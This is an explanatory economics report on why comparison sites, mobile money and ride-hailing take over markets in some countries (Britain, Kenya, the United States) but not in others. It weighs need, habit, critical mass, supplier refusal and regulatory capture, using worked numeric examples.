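# Why the same digital intermediary transforms one national market and fails in others

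## What an intermediary is and how its success is measured

A digital intermediary is an online service that earns money by connecting buyers with sellers, or people who pay with people who get paid. Price comparison sites collect insurance quotes from many sellers but don't insure anyone themselves. Mobile money lets people hold and send money through a phone account without a bank account. Ride-hailing lets a passenger order a car and driver through an app that sets the fare, and the company need not own the car.

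Services of this kind often succeed in one country and do badly in another with much the same software. Economists and regulators disagree about why. The disagreement now matters to forecasters too, because an AI agent (AI software that finds, compares and buys things for a person with little supervision) would also stand between buyer and seller.

### How each kind earns its money

In July 2026, the heads of three British comparison sites explained their business to the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee for *The regulation of the consumer insurance market* (2026). A driver who wants car insurance from MoneySuperMarket supplies 49 pieces of information. The site searches more than 200 car policies and lists the quotes, cheapest first. The driver then filters the list and picks a policy. The site earns money only if the driver buys the policy, in which case the insurer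 pays it a fixed fee negotiated in advance.

Mark Bailie, who runs the rival site Compare the Market, gave the committee figures for estimating that fee. In the year to June 2025 his site produced 42 million quotes and sold about 10 million policies. It earned about £420 million from insurance on £3.7 billion of premiums, which is roughly £42 a policy, or 11% of the premium. The driver pays the site nothing, but the insurer probably recovers the fee through premiums. Bailie said the fee does not affect an insurer's place in the list.

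Mobile money depends on shops as much as on phones. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), published by the phone operators' association GSMA, counts a service as mobile money only if people without bank accounts can use it and it has a network of cash points outside bank branches. A customer hands notes to a cash agent, a shop or kiosk that works for the service, and the agent transfers the same sum of electronic money to the customer's phone account. The customer can then send it by phone to, say, their mother in another town, who exchanges it for notes at a cash agent near her.

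Customer fees were the main source of revenue for over two-thirds of the providers that answered Storchi's survey in 2025, and cash agents earn a commission. M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, made deposits free and required no minimum balance, according to *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023). *Mobile Money* also reports that a cash agent can run out of either notes or electronic money, and that M-Pesa's agents topped up one or the other almost every day. By 2015 the average Kenyan household lived 1.4 km from a cash agent and 6.0 km from a bank branch.

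A ride-hailing company controls more of the sale than a comparison site does. A passenger types in a destination, the app shows a fare, and the company offers the trip to a nearby driver, who usually supplies the car. After the ride the company charges the passenger, keeps part of the fare and passes the rest to the driver. Insurers on a comparison site set their own prices, while a driver for Uber, the American company that pioneered the business, generally accepts the app's price or turns the trip down.

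All three businesses are two-sided markets, meaning each must attract two groups and neither group will join without the other. Drivers shopping for insurance want a site with many insurers, and passengers want an app with a car a few minutes away.

### Three pairs of countries

The first pair of markets is Britain and the United States. Steve Dukes of Confused.com told the Lords committee that about 80% of British customers who change car or home insurer buy the new policy through a comparison site. In America, the consumer research firm JD Power (2026) found that customers bought 47% of new car and home policies digitally, including purchases on insurers' own websites and apps. Citing the same research, Bailey reports in *Digital Disconnect* that one-third of insurance shoppers used an online tool to compare prices across brands. Bailey writes for Insurify, an American comparison site,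 which has an interest in the subject. Whether American insurers or American customers account for the difference is disputed.

The World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025) puts the share of adults with a mobile-money account in 2024 at 87.5% in Kenya and 32.8% in Nigeria. In 2021 the figures were 67% and 9%, according to Suri and colleagues, so Nigeria has been catching up from a very low start. The two explanations usually suggested for Nigeria's lower share are its rules on who may run such a service and its supply of banks.

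The United States and Germany are harder to compare by percentages, because Uber does not offer the same service in both. In most American cities, a person with an ordinary driving licence, a suitable car and a clean record can carry passengers for Uber. German law requires drivers to have a passenger-transport permit, and in 2015 a Frankfurt court banned Uber's private-driver service nationwide, but the company still operates in Germany through licensed taxi and car-hire firms.

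### How much of British car insurance goes through comparison sites

Comparison sites' share of car insurance is about a third, two-thirds or nearly everything, depending on what one counts. The figure of a third starts from Dukes's evidence that roughly 60% of car-insurance customers renew with their existing insurer, which leaves 40% who switch. If 80% of the switchers buy through a comparison site, the sites sell 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of all car policies in a year. Peter Duffy, whose company owns MoneySuperMarket, thought 80% was a fair average for car and home insurance together but too low for cars alone. Using 90% instead would raise the sites' share only to 36%.

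Others have counted differently. Economists at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, studied a large sample of policies in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). The Digital Comparison Association, the sites' trade body, gave two more figures in its *Written Evidence (CIM0037)*, and Insurance Times published results from a monthly customer survey.

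| What the figure counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who used a comparison site to look for cover | 94% | February to April 2026 | Insurance Times |
| Policies that switching customers bought through a site (car and home) | about 80% | 2026 | Financial Services Regulation Committee |
| Motor policies at 13 firms sold through a site, renewals included | 66% | January 2022 to March 2024 | Chan and colleagues |
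| New motor premiums, by value | 55–60% | cited in 2026 | Digital Comparison Association |
| Motor-insurance purchases | 33.7% | 2025 | Digital Comparison Association, from the research firm GlobalData |
| All car policies in a year, renewals included | about 32% | 2026 | worked out from the evidence to the Financial Services Regulation Committee |

The 66% seems to conflict with the 32%, since both include renewals, and with the same study's finding that only 35% of the sampled motor policies belonged to new customers. The definitions in the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) suggest an explanation. Each renewal has its own row in the data, and each row records the channel through which the insurer sold the policy. Even if all the new customers had come from comparison sites, they would account for only 35 of the 66 points,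 so at least 31 points must be renewals, presumably of policies that drivers first found on a comparison site and then kept.

So the 66% mostly reflects where insurers' customers originally came from. It is probably the number that matters to an insurer deciding whether it can afford to leave the sites. But the 13 firms had only about 57% of the motor market by premiums in 2022, and the rest may look different.

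The gap between 80% and 55–60% is harder to explain. Part of it may arise because one figure counts money and the other counts policies, and Dukes's figure combines car and home insurance. By either figure, the sites account for more than half of new business.

The figures at the top of the table differ because drivers can look at a site without buying through it. A driver can find the cheapest quote on a site, phone their current insurer with it, get a discount and stay. That driver is counted in the 94% but not in the 32%, and the site earns no fee even though it has lowered the price of a policy. Bailie's figures show that about three in four of Compare the Market's quotes, across all its products, did not end in a sale.

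A rough version of the same calculation is possible for the United States. JD Power's figures in Insurance Journal (2026) show that 57% of car-insurance customers shopped around in 2025 and about 30% of those switched, or 17% of all customers. If 47% of the switchers bought online, then about 8% of all customers switched online, by any route. Comparison sites accounted for some part of that 8%, compared with 32% in Britain. This estimate combines separate studies and misses people who started on a comparison site and finished by phone, but only a very large error would close a gap of that size. Americans do shop around, and JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) found that 53% did so in the latest year, collecting 3.5 quotes on average.

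### Registered and active mobile-money accounts

In mobile money, the number of registered accounts overstates use. Storchi reports that providers had 2.3 billion registered accounts worldwide in 2025. Customers used 894 million of them at least once in a 90-day period, and 593 million, or 25.7%, in a 30-day period. The industry added 268 million registered accounts during the year but 77 million monthly active ones.

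Registered accounts also outnumber the people who use them, because someone with SIM cards from two phone companies can register twice and an account that its owner has forgotten is still counted. The World Bank's survey, which questions people instead of counting accounts, found that 15.3% of the world's 6.04 billion adults had a mobile-money account in 2024, or about 925 million people. Providers had over two billion registered accounts that year, more than two for every adult who used the service.

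Adoption rates within a single country also depend on whether they count households or adults. Suri and colleagues report that 97% of Kenyan households had an M-Pesa account in 2014, but their figure for Kenyan adults seven years later is 67%. A household is included in the first figure even if only one member has an account.

The World Bank counts an adult as having a mobile-money account only if they used one in the past 12 months. This excludes forgotten accounts, but a single transfer is enough to qualify. Kenya's 87.5% therefore measures how many people mobile money reaches, and is only a weak guide to how much of their spending goes through it. In the same survey, only 55.8% of Kenyan adults had paid a shop or website by card or phone during the year.

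### What "takes over" means

An intermediary takes over a market when it handles most of the purchases, payments or trips that it could handle. Measuring its share requires deciding which transactions to include in the total, and that choice differs between the three cases.

For car insurance, the measure used below is comparison sites' share of new policies, meaning policies that drivers buy from an insurer they were not already with. Comparison sites play no part in automatic renewals, so counting renewals would make the sites look as if they had failed in countries where few people switch. Britain passes on this measure at about 80%, and would still pass at 55%. America almost certainly does not, since all online channels together sell less than half of its new policies. This measure leaves out the 60% of British drivers who stay with their insurer each year, so any discussion of how much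 the sites have changed the market should also give their share of all policies, which is about a third.

The ideal measure of mobile money's success would be the share of all payments that people make by phone, but nobody records cash payments well enough to compare countries that way. This report instead uses the share of adults who used mobile money in the past 12 months, and counts a majority as success. Kenya is well above that threshold and Nigeria is well below it. Kenya's result is evidence that using mobile money is normal there, but weaker evidence that it has replaced cash in shops.

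For ride-hailing, the measure is the share of all taxi and hired-car trips that passengers order through an app that sets the fare. Taxi trips ordered by app but charged at the city's metered rate do not count as ride-hailing. Some cities publish trip counts, but many do not. A ban on private drivers can keep the share low regardless of demand, so the legal position has to be reported with the percentage.

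There are five competing explanations for why an intermediary succeeds or fails in a country. The first is unmet need, the idea that an intermediary takes over where people previously had no good way to do the same thing. Habit may matter more, if people tend to keep buying, paying and travelling as they already do. The third is critical mass, the number of users above which a service grows by itself and below which it shrinks, so that small early differences between countries could become large ones. Fourth, suppliers can refuse to take part, and a site without insurers or an app without drivers has nothing to offer. Finally, rules and politics can decide the outcome when governments forbid a service, reserve it for incumbents (the firms that already served the market) or remove obstacles to it.

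## Explanations that start from users: need, habit and critical mass

In explanations based on need, users decide whether to adopt a new service by working out what it would save them. In explanations based on habit, they keep to what they know, and in those based on critical mass, they wait to see what other people do.

### Need

Economists who explain adoption by need argue that people switch to a new service when the money or time it saves them over the years is worth more than the one-time expense or effort of switching. A country where the old way is slow or expensive should therefore switch before one where the old way works well.

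The classic evidence comes from farming. In the early 1930s, American seed companies began selling hybrid corn on a large scale. It was bred by crossing selected strains and yielded more than ordinary seed. Farmers in some states adopted it years before farmers in others. To find out why, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to hybrid seed's share of corn land in each area. He compared when each curve began, how steeply it rose and the share at which it levelled off, and he explained the differences in all three largely by profit.

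Griliches retold the study for non-economists in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land under hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Much of the delay came from the supply of seed rather than from farmers. Breeders had to develop a separate hybrid for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s, so an Alabama farmer in 1940 had little choice but to plant the old seed.

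Once the seed was on sale, Iowa farmers still switched faster than Alabama farmers. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than the old seed almost everywhere, but the same percentage is worth more on good land. A 15% increase adds 7.5 bushels an acre to a field that used to yield 50, but only 3 to a field that used to yield 20. Farm size widens the gap, so a farmer with 100 acres of the better land would gain 750 bushels a year, while a farmer with 20 acres of the poorer land would gain 60. Farmers also notice a big difference sooner, which mattered because they doubted the new seed and almost none of them planted all their land with it the first time.

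Profit also explained where the curves levelled off. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Midwest was planted with hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas the share had stopped at 30 to 60%, because yields there were so low and erratic that many farmers would have lost money on the seed.

The same calculation applies to payments. Suppose a city worker sends money to her parents once a month, paying a bus driver $4 each time to carry the cash, and a phone transfer costs 50 cents (the figures are invented). Switching would save her $3.50 a month, or $42 a year. If registering, learning the menus and finding a cash agent is $10 worth of trouble, she recovers that in about three months. Her neighbour has a bank account and already sends money home each month for 60 cents. He would save $1.20 a year and need more than eight years to recover the same $10. Although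 they have the same phone and can use the same service, only she has a good reason to sign up.

Economists use the term leapfrogging for the idea that poor countries can skip a stage of technology. Americans have had credit cards since the late 1950s and debit cards since the mid-1980s, but the United States has fallen behind some developing countries in paying by phone. *Why Is the U.S. Lagging in Adopting Mobile Payments?* (Han and Wang, 2021) argues that this is a sensible choice by American cardholders, because paying by phone is too small an improvement on cards to justify switching. People who have only cash gain much more from phone payments, so they adopt them without first using cards. *Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging* (Han and Wang, 2025), a working paper first issued in March 2021 and since revised, presents a model in which payment technologies arrive one after another. The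 model fits the pattern across countries well, though other explanations might fit it too. *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015) found that mobile money has succeeded more often in poorer countries with little infrastructure, but could not separate the effect of those conditions from that of lighter regulation in the same countries.

Griliches could estimate the gain from hybrid corn without looking at who had adopted it, because corn yields and farm sizes were on record. People who explain adoption by need often lack such data. He was less careful at the end of his 1960 article, where he predicted that wherever farmers seemed to have passed up a profit, closer study would show that the profit was smaller than it looked. Anyone who reasons that way can explain away every case that contradicts the explanation. To test fairly whether need explains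 adoption, a researcher has to estimate the saving before looking at who adopted.

If need determines adoption, an intermediary should spread first and furthest where the existing options are worst. Within a country, the people with the most to gain should adopt it first, such as families far from a bank or drivers whose insurers quote widely different prices. A country that already has cheap bank transfers should show little interest in mobile money, however good the service is. If the saving grows in a country that has held back, people there should start using the intermediary even if their tastes stay the same.

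### Habit

People rarely do this calculation in practice. Someone who has bought car insurance from the same local office for twenty years knows whom to ring after a crash. Someone who has always paid in cash can see that the money is there, but to use a phone account they have to hand notes to a shopkeeper and trust a text message. Those who explain adoption by habit think such habits can outweigh a real saving. They also expect these habits to differ by country, because people learn how to shop and pay from their families and neighbours. Two countries with different customs would then respond differently to the same offer, possibly for a long time.

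Griliches's study of hybrid corn also tested this view. Sociologists before him had attributed early adoption of the seed to farmers' personality, education, economic status and social surroundings. Griliches tried measures of this kind, such as a state's standard of living, but they did not help explain why some states adopted faster than others. He accepted that personal traits could decide who adopted first within a community, but thought they averaged out between regions.

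He also admitted that the two accounts were hard to tell apart, because in America poor farmers and poor corn land tended to be in the same places. The best test was the western edge of the corn-growing region, where the land was bad for corn but the farmers were not poor. They adopted hybrids slowly, which suggests that the quality of the land was the cause.

Skinner and Staiger (2005), in *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers*, found that some American states consistently adopted new technologies early, including hybrid corn, tractors and beta blockers, a drug treatment for heart attacks. Early adoption was associated with higher high-school graduation rates in 1928 and with social capital, roughly the strength of people's ties to and trust in one another, but not with income per head. Corn yields cannot explain why doctors in a state were quick to prescribe a heart drug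 decades later, so some lasting trait of the people there, or of how information spread among them, seems to have mattered.

This is good evidence that places differ in more than profit. It is weaker evidence for habit, meaning loyalty to one old way of doing things, because what lasted in those states looks more like a general readiness to adopt new ones. Skinner and Staiger suggest that economic models help identify the regions that adopt early, and that social barriers may explain why others lag far behind.

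It is easy to mistake a lack of options for habit. Habit can explain a difference between two countries only if people in both can get the service, know about it and would save about as much by using it, yet still behave differently. The Alabama farmer of 1940 does not meet these conditions because he could not buy good seed. If Han and Wang are right, neither does the American who ignores phone payments, because she would gain almost nothing from them. A driver who telephones an insurer because the comparison sites list only a few companies also lacks options, even if the call looks old-fashioned.

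Trust is harder to classify, because the fear that a new service will lose one's money could count either as part of the economic calculation about switching or as habit. Griliches thought the line between economic and sociological causes was partly a matter of words. A workable rule is to treat the fear as economic when similar services have lost people's money, and as habit when it persists after neighbours have used the service safely for years.

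More than half of American car-insurance customers shopped around in 2025. If habit keeps comparison sites small in the United States, it would therefore have to be a preference for completing the purchase in a particular way, such as by phone with a person, rather than a general dislike of comparing prices.

If habit explains why an intermediary succeeds in one country and fails in another, the slower country should also be slow to adopt several unrelated services, and the gap should persist even when the savings grow. People without established habits, such as drivers buying their first insurance policy, should behave similarly in both countries, while older customers should differ. Migrants should keep their old habits for a while after they move. But customers may have formed their habits around what local firms offered, in which case habit would be a result of the market as well as a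 cause.

### Critical mass

The explanations so far treat each person as deciding alone, which is impossible in a two-sided market because the value of joining depends on who else has joined.

*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) gives the standard account, with payment cards as the main example. A card is useful to shoppers only if shops accept it, and to shops only if shoppers carry it. In the paper's basic model, the share of purchases made by card is the share of shoppers who want to use it multiplied by the share of shops that accept it. If half of shoppers want to use the card and 40% of shops accept it, shoppers make 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of purchases by card. If the share of shops rises to 80%, card payments double with no new cardholders.

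A card company therefore has to decide how to split its charges between the two sides as well as how much to charge in total. Many companies charge one side nothing, or less than it costs to serve, to attract the other. Makers of video-game consoles have done this with players and made their money from game developers. British comparison sites are likewise free for drivers and charge insurers.

Rochet and Tirole's basic model leaves out the difficulty of getting started, because its users pay only when they make a transaction and lose nothing by holding a card that few shops accept. Evans and Schmalensee's *Failure to Launch* (2010) examines this difficulty in online services that people can easily join and leave. Early users who find too few people on the other side drop out, which makes the service worse for those who remain. The paper shows that, under fairly weak assumptions about how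 people react, a new service cannot launch successfully unless it attracts enough members of both groups.

The arithmetic is simplest with a single group of users. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, explains a model that Rohlfs devised at Bell Laboratories for new telephone services. Suppose that if everyone in a country used a service, the keenest person would pay $100 a month for it, the least keen would pay nothing, and everyone else would be spread evenly in between. If only a fifth of people use it, each person will pay only a fifth of that amount. Now set the price at $16 and let people join or leave each month according to how many used the service the month before. Two countries that start on either side of 20% go in opposite directions:

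| Month | Country that starts at 19% | Country that starts at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 19% | 21% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 51% |
| 4 | 0% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 77% |
| In the end | 0% | 80% |

Critical mass here is 20% of the population, but it falls to 10% at a price of $9 a month. Above $25, no number of users can sustain the service, although three-quarters of people would pay more than that if everyone else were on it. *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms* (ten Kate and Niels, 2024) makes the same point about two-sided services, that a company can reduce the number of users it needs by keeping its early prices low. A rich company willing to lose money for a few years may therefore succeed with a service that a poorer one could not launch.

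Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a small difference can separate success from failure. He wrote mainly about riots but meant the model to cover new products as well. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 for installing a new payment app, the person with threshold 0 installs it first. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, two users are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have the app.

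If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still installs the app, but nobody else will join after seeing just one user. The app ends with one user instead of 100. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for any survey to detect.

In general, the share of people who have adopted at the next step equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current share of adopters. Granovetter wrote this as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share who have adopted at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when r(t + 1) equals r(t).

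Two nearly identical countries can therefore end up with very different numbers of users, so those numbers are a poor guide to what their people wanted. An observer who saw 100 users in one country and a single user in the other would probably look for a difference in need or culture, but in this example there is almost none.

A slightly wider spread of thresholds can tip a population of any size, even a country of 50 million that no one person could tip. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a group of 100. When the curve is narrow, at most about six people end up taking part. When its standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100.

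Chance also matters more when people watch a small circle. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 people drawn at random from a large city where thresholds are spread evenly. There is a 37% chance that a crowd has nobody willing to go first, and a further 14% chance that it has one such person but nobody to follow. About half the crowds therefore stop at one participant or none, although all come from the same city. The same kind of chance could affect a payment service that spreads town by town.

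The 100-person example exaggerates how fragile the process is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such changes, and so easier to predict. In the stalled group, for instance, if one more person installs the app on a whim, the chain restarts and reaches all 100.

A more serious problem is that critical mass can explain any result after the fact. If mobile money takes off in Kenya, it must have passed the threshold, and if it stalls in Nigeria, it must have fallen short. Evans (2011) recalls in *Platform Economics* a similar complaint about two-sided markets, that a theory of everything is a theory of nothing. He granted that it was hard to say formally where the theory stops applying, but replied that it is very informative in some cases and not in others, which is not much help to a forecaster.

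Granovetter acknowledged that the thresholds in his model are hard to measure before people act, and that inferring them from the order in which people adopted is "tautological". Companies have a similar problem. According to ten Kate and Niels, a company learns how users respond only at sizes close to those it has already reached, so it usually cannot tell whether it can reach critical mass at its prices.

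One way round this is to estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict adoption in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had data on the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's thresholds varied with their circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were worse than ordinary statistical ones where those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better where they explained more than half. The result is encouraging, but Granovetter advised caution, and it isn't a real forecast because nobody could have measured some of the circumstances before the women adopted.

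The explanation also fails where people do not care what other users do. A driver looking for a quote cares only about how many insurers the site lists, so for comparison sites critical mass has to work through the insurers. A mobile-money customer, by contrast, directly needs other people to send money to.

If critical mass decides whether a service succeeds, its share should end up either very low or high in most countries, with few in between. The early period should matter most. Evans, in *How Long Does a New Platform Have to Ignite or Fizzle*, gives a new service 18 to 24 months to take off, a figure he calls "totally subjective". A temporary push, such as a year of free transfers, should have permanent effects if it carries the service past critical mass. A service that has stalled for years should revive only after something identifiable changes, such as its price or the rules it operates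 under. Slow, steady growth over a decade would be evidence against critical mass. So would two countries with similar prices reaching the same share after starting with very different numbers of users.

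## Explanations that start from those who can block: suppliers, regulators and politicians

Suppliers and governments can block a service that people want, whereas explanations that start from users assume that anyone who wants it can have it. An insurer can decline to quote on a comparison site, and a city government can outlaw a ride-hailing app, no matter how many people want to use them.

### Suppliers who stay away

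A comparison site without the big insurers is of little use to most drivers, and whether an insurer joins depends largely on its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that listing on a site brings any insurer 50,000 new customers. Each is worth only £10 in profit, because they came for the lowest price and the insurer pays the site for each of them. The insurer also loses 5% of its old customers, who look for its price on the site and find a cheaper rival. Old customers are worth £40 each, since most of them used to renew without checking. Listing therefore raises profit only for an insurer with fewer than 250,000 old customers.

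An insurer with 1,000,000 customers loses 50,000 of them, worth £2 million, to gain £0.5 million, so it refuses. An insurer with 20,000 customers loses 1,000 of them, worth £40,000, for the same £0.5 million, so it lists. The break-even size is 250,000 customers. If four insurers with a million customers each cover most of a country's drivers, a site will open there with almost nothing to show. If forty insurers have 100,000 customers each, all of them will want to join. (They could not all gain 50,000 customers, of course, because one insurer's new customer is another's old one.)

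Refusing to list works only while the big insurer's customers stay away from the site. Suppose smaller insurers make the site popular, and the big insurer starts losing 4% of its customers there even though it isn't listed. Listing would then lose it one more percentage point, or 10,000 customers worth £400,000, but would still bring in £500,000, so it should join. Large insurers that stay out, as some in Britain and America have done for years, can therefore keep a site below critical mass, but they have less reason to stay out once the site has passed it.

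The example takes the site's charges as given. Economists who model comparison sites treat these charges as the site's main decision, because the site is a gatekeeper that sells access to buyers. *Information Gatekeepers on the Internet and the Competitiveness of Homogeneous Product Markets* (Baye and Morgan, 2001) models a site that charges sellers to advertise a price and shoppers to see the list. Without the site, each shopper can reach only one local seller, who charges as much as the shopper will pay.

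The site earns most by charging shoppers little enough that they all subscribe and charging sellers so much that only some of them advertise. If every seller advertised, they would undercut one another until their prices were all the same, and nobody would need the list. Some sellers are therefore missing from the site even though none of them opposes it.

British comparison sites, by contrast, charge only the insurers, and only for sales. Ronayne's working paper *Price Comparison Websites* (2015, revised 2020) models sites of this kind. It assumes that some buyers would compare a few insurers' own websites if there were no comparison site, and that the rest stay with their usual insurer. An insurer can therefore charge a high price that only its loyal customers will pay, or a low one that might win shoppers. In the model, insurers end up charging different and unpredictable prices, which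 gives shoppers a reason to compare.

Suppose that 70% of drivers shop around, that there are ten equal insurers, and that no driver will pay more than £100 above what a policy costs the insurer to provide. Without a site a shopper compares two insurers, and with one a shopper sees all ten. Ronayne's formulas then give these averages, all measured above the insurer's cost:

| Per driver | No site | With a site |
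|---|---|---|
| A driver who shops around pays | £27 | £36 |
| A driver who always renews pays | £37 | £79 |
| The average driver pays | £30 | £49 |
| Insurers keep | £30 | £30 |
| The site earns | nothing | £19 |

Insurers keep the same amount in both columns because each can always charge £100 and sell only to its loyal customers. These are three in ten of its drivers, so it would earn £30 for each driver it started with. Drivers therefore pay the whole of the site's £19. The site charges insurers £30 a sale, the highest fee at which anyone still switches. Above that, insurers could all charge the same price, and none would gain by undercutting the others because the fee would exceed the extra revenue.

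More sites would not bring the fee down in this model. Each shopper looks at only one site, so an insurer that left a site over its fee would lose that site's shoppers. A site that cut its fee would gain no shoppers, because they never see the fee. Ronayne cites a 2017 finding by the British competition authority that up to 89% of consumers used a single site.

Each shopper would still be right to use the site, because at the prices in the second column a driver who checked only two insurers would pay more than one who saw all ten. A comparison site could therefore take over a market and leave every driver worse off than before it existed, so its market share alone is not proof that it met a need.

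It is unclear whether this has happened in Britain. The result depends on drivers being able to compare prices without the site. In Baye and Morgan's model, no driver can do so, and shoppers gain from the site. Car insurance probably lies between these two cases. A driver who has to supply 49 pieces of information for a quote is unlikely to do it ten times, and some of those who now shop around would otherwise have renewed. When Ronayne allowed a site to turn loyal customers into shoppers, prices could rise or fall. Drivers who shop around also do better in his model if sites compete by offering them discounts. Compare the Market's fee averaged about £42 a policy in the year to June 2025. If insurers pass on all of a fee that size, drivers gain only if competition cuts premiums by more than the fee.

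In Ronayne's main case every insurer lists, but he notes that the market can also settle with as few as two insurers on the site. The others sell only to their loyal customers and earn just as much. Insurers can also weaken a site without refusing to join. Baye and Morgan (2004), in *Brand and Price Advertising in Online Markets*, found that when sellers advertise their brands to build loyalty, prices move closer together and a comparison site's list is worth less. In their model this advertising also lowers the sellers' own profits.

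If this explanation is right, comparison sites should do badly in countries where a few insurers with many loyal customers hold most of the market. Small and new insurers should list first, and the biggest should hold out longest. Drivers in different countries should respond similarly to similar quotes, and a site that persuades several large insurers to join should grow even if drivers' tastes don't change. The explanation is little help with ride-hailing, or with the shops that act as cash agents for mobile money, because no single driver or shop is big enough to matter.

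### Incumbents and the law

Taxi owners cannot keep an app out of a city by refusing to join it, since the app can recruit other drivers, but they can ask the government to keep it out. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, explained why governments often agree. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas economists had mostly thought of it as a way to protect the public from monopolies and other market failures. The state can give an industry subsidies, control over who may enter the trade, restrictions on rival products, or fixed prices. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he thought firms usually prefer control over entry to subsidies, because newcomers would take a share of the subsidies.

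Consumers usually outnumber the industry, but each of them has little at stake. Suppose a city has 4,000 taxi drivers and a million other residents. A ban on ride-hailing is worth $1,500 a year to each taxi driver, or $6 million in total. It costs each resident $10 a year in higher fares, or $10 million in total, so the city as a whole loses $4 million. With only $10 a year at stake, hardly any residents will find out about the ban, let alone go to a council meeting, while the taxi drivers will hire a lawyer, fill the public gallery and remember how each councillor voted.

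Stigler's evidence for this was thin. He compared the limits that American states placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers relied on trucks, and stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks most directly. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long railway hauls may also have had fewer people, which would have made heavy trucks less dangerous there. Stigler also expected large, well-organised occupations to obtain licensing laws early, but described his results as "not robust".

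Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory further, thinks it explains how regulators behave better than why rules begin or end. In Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), he describes working on a White House committee in 1970–71 that wanted more competition in road and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican minority leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that the plan had to be dropped because truckers and their union were active in most members' districts. As president in 1975, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years all of it was law. By then inflation was high and the government was paying for bankrupt railways, so the old rules had become too expensive to keep.

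Existing rules are therefore hard, though not impossible, to change. Incumbents facing a new intermediary may not need politicians to pass new rules. Many cities required taxi drivers to hold licences long before ride-hailing apps existed, so taxi owners had only to ask for the law to be enforced.

### Users as allies

Stigler's argument depends on consumers not knowing what they stand to lose. Passengers who already use an app do know, and Culpepper and Thelen (*Are We All Amazon Primed?*, 2019) argue that this gives some companies a political defence that older monopolies lacked. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, so they are glad when the state controls its prices, whereas they both like and depend on services such as Uber and Amazon. Politicians are reluctant to annoy these users, and the company may not need to lobby.

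The company can also organise its users, something consumers in Stigler's account find hard to do for themselves. When American cities proposed rules it opposed, Uber often added a button to its app that let passengers send the city government an objection the company had written.

Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between a company and its users to break when users see that their interests conflict, or when a dispute makes them think as citizens instead of customers. In Denmark, taxi companies suggested that Uber's drivers could charge less because they evaded tax. The country's largest union then hired a comic actor for videos about the harm tax evasion did to public services. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the dispute.

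For their support to help a company, users also have to vote where the decision is made. Uber's passengers are mostly local, but the guests of Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, vote elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen use this difference to explain why many cities have been stricter with Airbnb than with Uber. They also think that courts and competition authorities are the most likely to restrain such companies, since judges and officials have less to fear from angry users. They offer these cases as illustrations and say that the phenomenon was too recent for a systematic test.

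Studies of American cities give some support to both sides. *Uber Über regulation?* (Tzur, 2019) examined the 40 largest and found that established taxi interests somewhat limited cities' acceptance of ride-hailing, though 77.5% of the cities approved it. *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* (Paik, Kang and Seamans, 2019) studied bans between 2011 and 2015 and found that politicians who faced less competition for their seats were more likely to ban ride-hailing companies. One would expect this if incumbents always press for a ban and fear of losing an election stops politicians from granting it.

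### What a regulator loses by waiting

In the invented city, suppose that all 4,000 taxi drivers will vote according to what the council does about ride-hailing, and that one app user in fifty will do the same. A ban gains the council 4,000 votes. If the app has 10,000 users, the council loses only 200 votes by banning it, so it can safely do so. At 200,000 users the council loses as many votes as it gains, and at 400,000 it loses twice as many. As the app grows, the council has less to gain from a ban the longer it waits, even if the arguments for and against the ban stay the same.

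A company that understands this will grow before arguing its case. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use that term for businesses whose plans depend on changing the law, and list growing "too big to ban" among their tactics. Uber moved quickly enough for this tactic to work. Paik and colleagues report that an Uber team typically took about eight weeks, and sometimes only four days, to launch in a new American city, usually without first asking the city's permission. UberX, Uber's private-driver service, reached 90% of the 208 American markets in the study between the summers of 2013 and 2015.

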